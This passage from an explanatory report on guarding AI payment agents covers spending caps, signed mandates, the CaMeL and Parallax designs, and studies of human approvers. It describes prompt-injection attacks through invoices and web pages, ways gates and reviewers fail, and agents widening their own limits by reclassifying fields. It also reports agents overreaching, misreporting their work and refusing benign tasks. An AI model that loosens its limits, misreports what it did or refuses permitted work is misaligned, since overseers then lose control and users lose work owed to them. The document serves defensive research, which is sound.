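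The calculation holds only if every payment passes through the gate (complete mediation) and the gate keeps a running total that the agent cannot reset and that includes payments still in progress. If the cap resets at midnight, an error that begins on Monday evening and is discovered on Thursday evening spans four calendar days, so the worst loss is £40,000. A cap on every 24-hour period reduces it to £30,000. If the subsidiary runs four agents with separate caps, the limit for the company is £120,000.

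The three-day figure assumes that people will notice an error within that time, which the gate does not enforce. If nobody notices until a supplier complains about a bill that is 30 days overdue, the maximum loss rises to £300,000. The company can remove this dependence by capping the total an agent may pay out before a person has to renew its mandate. With a £40,000 cap, the agent cannot lose more than £40,000, however long an error goes unnoticed.

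Stopping an agent can also take longer than expected. Lee and Lee revoked an agreement while software was making repeated requests under it. When the software checked for revocation before every action, the first refusal came after 34 milliseconds. When it reused the result of each check for five seconds to save time, 99 more requests went through. Another version read the agreement but not the register that recorded revocations, and it was still approving requests when the test ended after 30 seconds.

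The formula counts only money paid out. The true loss is usually less than £30,000, because some of the money will have gone to real suppliers for real goods, but other kinds of harm can be larger. A £500 payment to a company under sanctions could bring a fine many times that size. If an agent wrongly refuses to pay the only supplier of a vital part, the formula counts no loss even though the factory stands idle. Trading also needs a different formula. The loss on shares bought with the buyer's own money is limited to the purchase price, but someone who sells borrowed shares for £2,000 can lose far more than that if the price rises.

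Even with these conditions, the argument is stronger than the others, because a company can inspect its caps, records and procedures for stopping an agent in a way that it cannot inspect a language model's future behaviour.

### Noticing a departure

An agent whose only job is to pay invoices has no reason to request a list of employees, so a single such request justifies an alarm. The same request from a general office assistant could be routine. If that assistant makes 1,000 requests a day and 2 percent look unusual, staff get 20 alarms a day and will probably start to ignore them.

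Departures that stay within the mandate are much harder to spot. The payment for the leaking valves looked like any other. A careful thief would also keep well below the caps. If a typical invoice is for £200, five payments of £2,000 in one day stand out, but one false £200 invoice a day does not. At that rate, stealing £30,000 would take 150 days. The number of days in the loss formula therefore depends partly on how much the thief takes each day, and a company that assumes three days should check which kinds of theft it would find in that time.

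### Why the goal has to be explicit

A reviewer can only call a payment within the limits wrong if they know what the agent should have achieved. Mills distinguishes three kinds of data that a financial agent needs. **Goal data** sets out what the agent should achieve, why, and on whose behalf. **Observation data** is what the agent can see, such as prices, product terms and the customer's finances. **Outcome data** records what the agent did, what resulted, and whether that met the goal. Mills warns that an agent with poor goal data will "pursue the wrong objective competently", which can be expensive.

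Suppose a saver asks an agent to find the best interest rate for £20,000. The agent compares every product on the market, reads the terms correctly and puts the money into a three-year bond at 5 percent. But the saver needs the money in six months for a house deposit. The agent has excellent observation data and breaks no limit, but nobody has told it about the house, so a more capable agent would make the same mistake.

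Outcome data reveals the error only if someone compares it with the right goal. The bond is a success if judged by interest earned. An explicit goal would specify the highest rate among accounts that allow withdrawal by June, and the gate could enforce the withdrawal condition by refusing any product with a longer lock-in.

People often cannot state their goals so neatly. Mills notes that a consumer may have several objectives at once, which depend on their finances and may never have been put into words. No written list of goals will cover every situation, so a cautious design has the agent ask the user when the list doesn't apply, though this is less convenient.

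A written requirement is also not enough if the gate cannot find the information it covers. Lee and Lee built a gate to remove the identities of exporters and buyers from certificates before a language model read them. The gate removed the identities in all 105 test cases where they had their own fields, but let them through in all seven other cases, where they appeared elsewhere, such as in free text.

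### Who may write the limits

An agent that helps write its own limits can loosen them, as the invoice agent could when it was allowed to add suppliers to the approved list. Lee and Lee propose a general rule that an agent may be subject to rules and may draft them, but may never put them into force. In their design, publishing a rule requires a record of human approval, issued by a service that no agent can reach. The record works once, expires soon, and contains a fingerprint of the exact draft, so nobody can alter the text after approval.

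The agent still has influence, because it writes the text that a busy person may approve without much thought, and an attacker can plant instructions in the material it drafts from. Lee and Lee tested how much damage a single approved draft could do by making 90 separate edits to one agreement and checking each against all 344,512 requests. Seventy-five of the edits changed what an agent could do or weakened its duties.

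Six of those edits did not change the text of the rules. The agreement sorted the certificate's fields into classes by sensitivity, and these edits only moved a field into a less sensitive class. Moving the buyer's name into the public class allowed 80 requests that the system had refused. A program that compared the old and new text of the rules therefore missed all six edits.

The invoice agent could exploit the same gap. Suppose its policy exempts "established suppliers" from some checks, and the agent maintains the field that marks a supplier as established. The agent can then exempt any supplier without changing the policy. Lee and Lee conclude that a change to a classification needs the same review as a change to a rule.

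Exact wording mattered too. When Lee and Lee read their criteria for spotting a loosened rule literally, 33 of the 69 harmful edits to the rules' text escaped special review. When they read the criteria as covering any relaxation, none escaped, but the program also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

These results show that such loopholes exist, but not how common they are, because Lee and Lee designed the edits to loosen the agreement and tested them in their own model of the rules. They measured whether a draft reached a reviewer but did not test whether the reviewer would catch the problem. Review also takes staff. In their simulations, a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating companies.

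### A mandate as a signed document

Kayhan's maker and checker can ask each other what a payment is for, but a shop that receives an order from an agent has nobody to ask. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, says the shop, the bank and the regulator still need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

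The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses these questions with signed documents. Google announced the protocol in September 2025. The company later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, which confirmed the donation on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. The FIDO Alliance reported that version 0.2 added support for purchases an agent makes while the user is absent.

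The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products and assembles an order. The trusted surface, such as a screen in a banking app, shows the user what they are about to authorise and collects their signature. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The merchant sells the goods, and the merchant's payment processor handles the money. One company may fill several roles.

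The shopping agent is the proposer, and the other parties share the roles of gate and executor. AP2 assumes that prompt injection can't be prevented, so it treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must perform every check, and the trusted surface may not use a language model at all.

There are two kinds of mandate, one for the goods and one for the money, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concerns a pair of gold trainers:

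| | Checkout mandate (the goods) | Payment mandate (the money) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | One pair of these trainers, from this shop | At most $200, to this shop |
| Closed | This signed order, for $199 | $199 from this card, for this order |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

A user who is present sees the final order and signs the closed mandates, acting as an approver on the autonomy spectrum. A user who wants to leave signs the open mandates instead and acts as an observer. The agent later finds the trainers, fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them with another agent.

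The merchant signs the order, and both closed mandates contain a hash of the signed order, which acts as its fingerprint. If the merchant raises the price to $299 after approval, the order's hash changes and no longer matches either mandate. The same check stops anyone from using the payment mandate for a different order. Each closed mandate also contains the hash of the open mandate it relies on, so the agent cannot present a closed mandate with more generous conditions than the user signed. After these checks, the merchant and the payment processor issue signed receipts, which either side can use in a dispute.

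All this establishes what the agent may buy, but not how it chose. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, and the agent itself drafts the open mandates. Suppose a user asks for running shoes, and the agent drafts a mandate for fashion trainers. If the user approves it without reading closely, every later check will pass. The shopper here is subject to the same influence that Lee and Lee describe for the reviewer.

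An attacker's text on a web page could also lead the agent to a poor product. AP2's documentation acknowledges this risk but says the constraints keep the worst impact "strictly bounded". The impact is bounded only by the limits the user signed. If good trainers cost $90 and the limit is $200, the agent can still waste $110 without breaking any rule.

### Permitted payments that add up

The invoice agent could get a bill of 30,000 euros past its clerk by splitting it. The remedy is a cumulative limit, which AP2 calls a budget. The check is:

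new payment + all earlier payments under this mandate ≤ budget

With a budget, splitting a bill doesn't get around the cap on each payment, because the parts count towards the same total. But the budget is a separate constraint that someone has to include. A mandate can allow repeat payments "on demand", and the maximum number of payments is optional. If such a mandate caps each payment at $200 but sets neither a budget nor a maximum number of payments, it doesn't limit the total that can be spent before it expires.

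Confusion over units can also cause errors. AP2's documentation defines the cap on a single payment in whole cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars, and the example budget of 1,000.00 seems to be in dollars too. A programmer who confuses cents with dollars could set a cap a hundred times too high, much as the German comma turned 980 euros into 98,000.

A cumulative limit also fails if the same authorisation can be used twice. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay (2026) examined a version of AP2 that preceded 0.2. It checked signatures and expiry dates but did not require anyone to check that a mandate was used only once. They built a verifier that accepts each mandate a single time, and only for the task, agent and merchant named in it. In their simulation, it stopped every repeated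 or redirected payment, with a delay of about 3.8 milliseconds, while a verifier that checked only signatures and dates stopped none. This difference was almost certain from the start because the simpler verifier kept no record of earlier payments, but it does show that a valid signature does not prevent a mandate from being reused.

Version 0.2 of AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. Ordinary code on the shopping agent's side is mainly responsible for enforcing this rule. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. A careful provider would do so anyway, since a company that has lost control of its agent may also have lost control of the code around it.

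Cumulative limits work best for things that can be counted, such as money, but some harmful combinations of actions have no natural total. An agent might use one permitted step to learn a customer's address, another to learn when the customer is away, and a third to send both to a stranger. Lee and Lee list this problem as unsolved in their design, which judges each action separately. They suggest limiting how much sensitive information an agent can see in one session, but they have not designed such a limit. It would slow an agent that collects data in bulk but would probably not stop one that needs only two facts.

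### Mandates that widen over time

A narrow mandate tends to grow. After six months without a serious error, the subsidiary's clerks are tired of approving invoices for £2,400, so the finance director raises the cap to £5,000 per invoice and £25,000 per day. The decision may well be sensible, but it also raises the worst loss over three days from £30,000 to £75,000, and the director should see that figure before signing.

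A mandate that expires every quarter forces someone to reconsider it, because the agent keeps its authority only if a person renews it. AP2's specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the open mandate for the gold trainers lasts one hour. An invoice agent works all year, so its mandate has to last longer to avoid constant renewals. If renewals are frequent, people can also start approving them out of habit, and then they add little protection.

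At renewal, Lee and Lee show reviewers only the difference between the current rules and the proposed ones. This makes a single change easy to spot but gradual growth harder to spot, because seven successive rises of 10 percent nearly double a limit while each one looks minor. A reviewer who also sees the original mandate from two years ago would notice the increase.

### The older debate over services and agents

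People were debating the commercial pressure to give AI systems more freedom long before companies had agents that could pay invoices. Some researchers hoped to keep AI safe by building only "tools", which answer questions but leave every action to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. A tool that waits for a person is slower and more expensive than an agent that acts on its own. Agents should also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to examine and which calculations to run can learn more than one that works only with what it is given.

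In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as what he called comprehensive AI services, in which developers build systems to perform particular tasks with limited time and resources. He argued that a large collection of such services, including services that develop new ones, could match the abilities of a single general agent. No system in the collection would need to pursue long-term goals of its own.

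Evidence from finance so far offers some support for both Branwen and Drexler. Firms have moved quickly from tools to agents, as Branwen predicted, but the limited scope and human oversight that Mills found are closer to Drexler's picture.

Separating decisions from execution also weakens Branwen's two reasons. A gate written in code takes milliseconds, so most of the delay he had in mind comes from human approval. Most of the choices that make an agent more intelligent, such as which calculation to run next, happen inside the proposer, and a gate on payments does not affect them. The commercial pressure remains, but it is now pressure to loosen the policy, because a company gets more work out of the same agent with higher caps and fewer escalations.

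*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing agency from the reasoning itself by building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. One proposed use is as a guardrail for agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

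This kind of guardrail might have stopped the payment for the leaking valves if someone had mentioned the leak in an email it could read. No written rule in the company's policy would have stopped it. But a probability threshold does not limit the total loss. With a threshold of 1 percent and 10,000 payments a year, even a guardrail with perfectly accurate estimates could let through an average of up to 100 harmful payments a year. The company would still need its caps to limit what those payments cost.

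## Adversarial tests of gates and separated agents

A company can calculate how much money it could lose under its caps, but not how often an attack will get past the gate or how often the gate will block legitimate work. Researchers measure both by attacking agents in simulated offices and banks. In these tests, the strictest designs stop nearly every attack but leave many ordinary tasks unfinished. The tests rarely include honest mistakes like the payment for the leaking valves.

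### What the tests count

The main result reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. A gate that refused every payment would have a perfect score of zero, so a useful test also counts the legitimate tasks that the agent completes, the legitimate actions that the gate refuses, and the delay that the checks add. In one experiment in *CT0* (2026), a guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64 but also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks, so stopping attacks did not require losing as many tasks as the first guard did.

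Many of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each test case pairs a task with a goal from the same setting and hides the attacker's instruction in material that the agent reads while doing the task. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 cases, and the four settings together have 629.

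Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the simulated accounts, inboxes and calendars before and after, and by checking the agent's answer. Debenedetti and Zhang's team avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge. But code can also score a run wrongly. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that booked the hotel its user had asked for and then quoted the hotel's reviews, in which an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel. The scoring code counted the attack as successful because the answer contained the second hotel's name.

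In 2024 tests, hidden instructions succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent in nearly half of cases. One of the best simple defences gave the agent a kind of temporary narrow mandate by making it choose the tools for its task before it read anything untrusted. This cut attack success to 7.5 percent because an agent that had chosen only a tool for reading email, for example, could not then send any. But in 17 percent of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The same is true of the invoice agent, which needs a way to propose payments to do its job.

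### CaMeL: a plan written before the invoice is open

Debenedetti was also the first author of CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design that offers some protection even when the task and the attack need the same tools. It builds on the two-model design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's steps, which would work as follows if a clerk asked a CaMeL version of the invoice agent to pay invoice 2093.

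1. A **privileged model** reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An **interpreter**, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter calls a **quarantined model**, which has no tools. This model returns values in a fixed format, such as a number for the amount. The privileged model never sees them.
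4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its arguments and their records to a policy, also written as code, which allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

The program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice 2093")
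details = ask_quarantined_model("supplier and amount", invoice)
account = look_up_account(details.supplier)
pay(account, details.amount)
```

In CaMeL, the privileged model is the proposer, and the interpreter is both gate and executor. As with any plan-then-execute agent, a hidden instruction in the invoice can't add a step but can falsify the amount, so CaMeL needs the records and the policy as well as the two models.

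Choosing that policy is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The invoice agent could never pay under this rule, because it reads every amount from an invoice. The company could take the amount from its own purchase order instead, but then it would pay the full price even for a partial delivery.

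Untrusted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. If the program pays overdue invoices today and schedules the rest, a false due date can change whether an invoice is paid today or scheduled. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They also acknowledge a flaw that other researchers found in the interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

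### The cost in unfinished tasks

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, compared with 198 against an undefended agent. But without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the undefended agent completed 68. They had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, which may explain part of the gap.

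Some of CaMeL's successes against attackers are less impressive because the agent gave up early, which is enough to avoid most attacks. With a different model, *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 runs in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then ended with a message, typically after fetching the information but before doing anything with it.

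Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data, which is also why a plan-then-execute agent gets stuck on a credit note.

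The design also uses more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that they used 1.88 times as many tokens as undefended agents.

### Attacks that pass between agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore split AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. In the banking tasks, one agent handles payments, one reads files and one manages the account. The study used a later version of the benchmark with more attacker goals, which gave 949 cases per model.

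Running CaMeL inside every agent was not enough. For example, the file agent may return the text of an invoice, which the coordinator then includes in a message to the payment agent. The payment agent treats that message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the supplier's text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, the weakness exists in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text, because some request will always lead one agent to read the text and pass it to another.

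Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two compartments, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any message whose instructions depend on tool output. Only the instructions reach the receiving agent's privileged model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
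| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the third column was a case of boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped all of these attacks, and it reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by only another 3.2 points on average.

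In the second column, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so no defence could improve its score on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since people who adapted their attacks in a large public competition found weaknesses in every leading model tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a low rate for a different reason. It completed only 28 percent of ordinary tasks, so it probably often fails at the attacker's tasks too.

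Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off all of CaMeL's policies to avoid choosing among them arbitrarily. Their results therefore measure how well CaMeL protects the plan, not how well it would catch a false amount in a payment the plan already contained.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time, as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the complete program before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool then tests that map against rules about the order of steps. A rule that might have saved the manufacturer from paying for the leaking valves would be:

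AG(pay ⇒ delivery_checked)

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the program pays, it has already checked the delivery. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can then revise the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, but in 17 of those 59 they both refused a plan for a legitimate task. Results were worst on the 16 banking tasks, where both systems refused 6 and CaMeL completed only 6. A finance director would probably find that unacceptable, although a stronger model or a better policy might do much better.

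A second experiment tested security team tasks, where an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL cannot express them, so the comparison shows that CaMeLoT can check rules CaMeL cannot, but not how often such rules are needed.

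### Parallax: testing with the proposer already lost

CaMeL tries to keep the proposer's plan honest. Fokou assumes that an attacker already controls the proposer and asks what the rest of the system can still prevent. Two of the four principles of Parallax are the separation of reasoning from execution and the independent validator between them. The other two are:

- **Information flow control:** labels follow sensitive data through the system, much like CaMeL's records, so that an agent that reads a password cannot later send it to an outside address.
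- **Reversible execution:** the system saves a copy of whatever it is about to change or delete.

The last principle is of little help with payments. Fokou accepts that the system may be unable to reverse actions that have effects outside it, and recommends human approval for them.

Validation has four tiers, starting with the most predictable checks, and an error in any tier blocks the action. The table gives each tier's median delay and the number of attacks it stopped in Fokou's tests.

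| Tier | Check | Median delay | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Written rules about the type of action and its target | Under 1 millisecond | 43 |
| 1 | 37 rules for dangerous patterns and a trained classifier, either of which can block | 1.9 seconds | 163 |
| 2 | A second language model, limited by default to 100 calls a day | 2.1 seconds | 73 |
| 3 | A person, whose silence for five minutes counts as refusal | Not reported | 1 |

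Most of the delay at tier 1 comes from loading software inefficiently, which Fokou expects to fix. The model at tier 2 sees only the proposed action, so nothing in the agent's conversation can mislead it, but it also lacks the context to judge an ambiguous case.

Parallax also tests its own separation each time it starts. The agent's process tries to write a file, read a file and open a forbidden network connection, and the system does not run if any attempt succeeds. This is a practical way to look for gaps in complete mediation, but it finds only gaps that someone thought to test for.

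Fokou first attacked agents in the usual way, using three language models. All three refused every harmful request, with or without Parallax, so the experiment could not show whether the validator worked. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did comply in a brief trial. Fokou then removed the language model and sent harmful actions directly to the validator, a method called **assume-compromise evaluation**. This is a harder and more informative test of a gate because the proposer's refusals cannot affect the result.

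The test had 280 harmful actions in nine categories, including prompt injection, multi-step manipulation, harmful chains of tool calls, disguised commands, compromised sub-agents and attacks on the validator itself. With default settings, Parallax blocked 277 of them (98.9 percent) and refused none of 50 legitimate actions, though a sample of 50 could easily miss a refusal rate of a few percent. With maximum security, it blocked all 280 but refused 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. The counts in the table add up to 280, so they cannot all come from the default run, which blocked 277.

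The two settings differ in where they use the classifier. It had learned to recognise injected text rather than harmful actions, so it mistook ordinary emails and file changes for attacks and caused 14 of the 18 wrong refusals. The default setting exempts seven types of action from the classifier, including sending email and deleting files, and sends them to the second language model instead. That model misjudged all three attacks that got through.

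If the manufacturer's agent proposed 10,000 legitimate payments a year and a clerk spent four minutes on each refusal, the stricter setting's 36 percent refusal rate would take up 240 hours of the clerk's time. Under the default setting, some actions depend on the second model, and Fokou notes that its verdicts can vary from run to run. Those actions therefore have no deterministic evaluation and fall outside the guarantee that He and Yu's argument provides.

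Ma and Schmid also tested a gate against a proposer that an attacker fully controlled. Their executor accepts only a request that exactly matches an approved one, as in Fatmi's design. It rejected all 25 attempts to alter, reuse or forge an approval and accepted all 4 legitimate requests. In a small payment study, it rejected four unauthorised transfers and made the legitimate one. Correct software should get every one of these cases right, because a fingerprint either matches or doesn't.

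### Who wrote the attacks, and whether they could change

Fokou wrote both the attacks and the defences. The first version of the policy missed several kinds of sensitive file, so Fokou added rules for them and 17 more patterns, then reported the results of the improved version. This is a sensible way to improve a policy, but it means the final score partly measures how well the rules fit attacks Fokou had already seen. A similar design in *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) also needed a round of policy revisions before it blocked every attack on two benchmarks. The perfect score that He and Yu reported also came from their own benchmark.

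AgentDojo is more independent, because many teams use it to test designs that its creators had no part in. CaMeL is a partial exception, since it shares some authors with AgentDojo. Another weakness is that models may come to recognise a well-known benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present, and suspect that it associated the settings with prompt injection.

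Whether attackers can adapt to a defence matters more than who wrote the test. Debenedetti and Zhang's team warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack, and intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add new attacks. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised attack success by about 10 percentage points. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks automatically, but few succeeded against CaMeL or another design that enforces its rules outside the language model.

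This is expected given CaMeL's structure, because no wording can add a line to a finished program. There is no similar reason to trust the classifier and the second language model in Parallax. Both judge content, so an attacker who can try again may find a version that passes. Fokou used a fixed set of actions, so the score of 98.9 percent is best read as an upper estimate for those tiers. The written rules at tier 0 should hold up better, at least for the actions they cover.

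None of this evidence comes from real payments. Parallax's tests have no named payment actions, and Ma and Schmid's payment study had five transfers. AgentDojo's bank is the most substantial test, but it has only 16 tasks, such as paying one bill or summarising a statement. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which text from third parties sometimes contains instructions that the agent should follow. Invoices often contain such instructions. A note that a supplier has changed banks may be true or fraudulent, and an agent that ignores all such notes will eventually send a payment to a closed account.

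### Blocked attacks and permitted mistakes

A gate's score also depends heavily on its policy. Ma and Schmid tested Faramesh, Fatmi's gate, with their own policies. On AgentDojo, 22.9 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 31.5 percent without a defence. Fatmi had found no way to bypass the same gate in 20,000 attempts. Both results can be true because an attack doesn't need to bypass a gate whose policy allows the harmful action.

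Ma and Schmid's own system let through 4 of the 629 attacks and completed 61 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 70 percent for the undefended agent. The policy permitted the actions in all four attacks. In three, the agent dealt with the wrong person or account, or the policy lacked the context to tell whether it had. In the fourth, the agent made a permitted change to the wrong object.

Their system's gate also explains its refusals with a coarse reason and a safe next step from a fixed list, such as saving a draft for approval. In a sample of 50 attacked tasks, these explanations raised the share the agent completed from 70 to 86 percent, and no attack succeeded. This suggests that a short, fixed explanation can help an honest agent without revealing much, though these attackers did not adapt to the hints.

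Agents can also make mistakes without an attacker. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, an agent that could not find data for the dates or machine the user had named returned data for a nearby date or a different machine. The program carried on because its author had written it before seeing the answer. An invoice agent that fetched November's order instead of December's could make a payment that passes every check.

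CaMeLoT can catch some of these errors by comparing the plan with the request. A language model selects requirements from a fixed list, such as "this action must happen" or "nothing else may change", and ordinary code turns them into rules. CaMeLoT identified exactly the right set of actions for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, but for only 12 of the 16 banking tasks. Even a perfect version would confirm only that the plan includes the payment the clerk asked for, not that the valves work.

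Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes 10,000 payments a year, 50 of which are mistakes that comply with the policy, and attackers try to cause 5 more payments. A gate that blocks 98.9 percent of attacks will probably stop all 5, but it will let all 50 mistakes through. Its block rate would be the same if there were 500 mistakes, because the rate measures only attacks.

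## Studies of people approving proposed actions

The payment for the leaking valves complied with the policy, so only a person could have stopped it. Suppose the manufacturer now has its clerk approve every payment. The agent proposes 800 payments a month, 1 percent of them are bad, and the clerk catches 80 percent of the bad ones. The average number of bad payments that still go out each month is:

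800 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 1.6

Without the clerk, all eight would go out. The clerk therefore prevents most of the damage, but would catch all eight in only about one month in six. This calculation assumes that the clerk catches 80 percent of errors, but in recent experiments, people supervising AI agents caught far fewer.

### How many errors people catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it failed one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no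 measurable difference. The clerk is in a similar position, because every payment that reaches the clerk has already passed the gate.

People did much worse in a larger experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. The study had 1,053 paid testers, and partway through each session a research firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on a practice project, and a clerk handling an employer's money would probably take more care.

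The best rate of stopping actions that went beyond the user's request comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People who reviewed each action separately stopped 60 percent of these overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238. Another group first wrote standing rules and then reviewed only the actions those rules referred to them. That group let through 133 of 199 overreaching actions. The two groups did not see the same mix of actions, so the rules may not have made anyone less careful.

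The table applies these rates to the manufacturer's eight bad payments.

| What people reviewed | Share of bad actions caught | Bad payments that would go out, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's payments, as assumed above | 80% | 1.6 |
| An agent's actions over a simulated day | 60% | 3.2 |
| Code with silent defects | 39% | 4.9 |
| A dangerous command among routine ones | 14% | 6.9 |

None of the people in these studies was reviewing payments, and the rates differ too much for a company to use one as an estimate for its own clerk. The company also needs to know how often its clerk refuses good payments, just as it would with a gate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct work alone.

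### Believing the agent

**Over-reliance** is accepting an automated system's output when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without an AI model's suggestions on 122 difficult items. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, which is the kind of case an approver is meant to catch, they made no significant difference.

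People who miss an error usually feel confident. For 34 of the 43 silent defects that participants missed in the coding study, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company would learn little by asking its clerk to confirm that a payment is correct. Time was a better sign of a missed defect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

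Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check an agent that operates a web browser. One participant wanted a pizza and two side dishes. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. In a later study with 12 people, the researchers tried a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, though 12 people are too few to rule out a modest gain.

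Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an earlier experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Fatmi's gate discards the agent's justification, but a clerk who reads it can be persuaded by it.

### Approval fatigue

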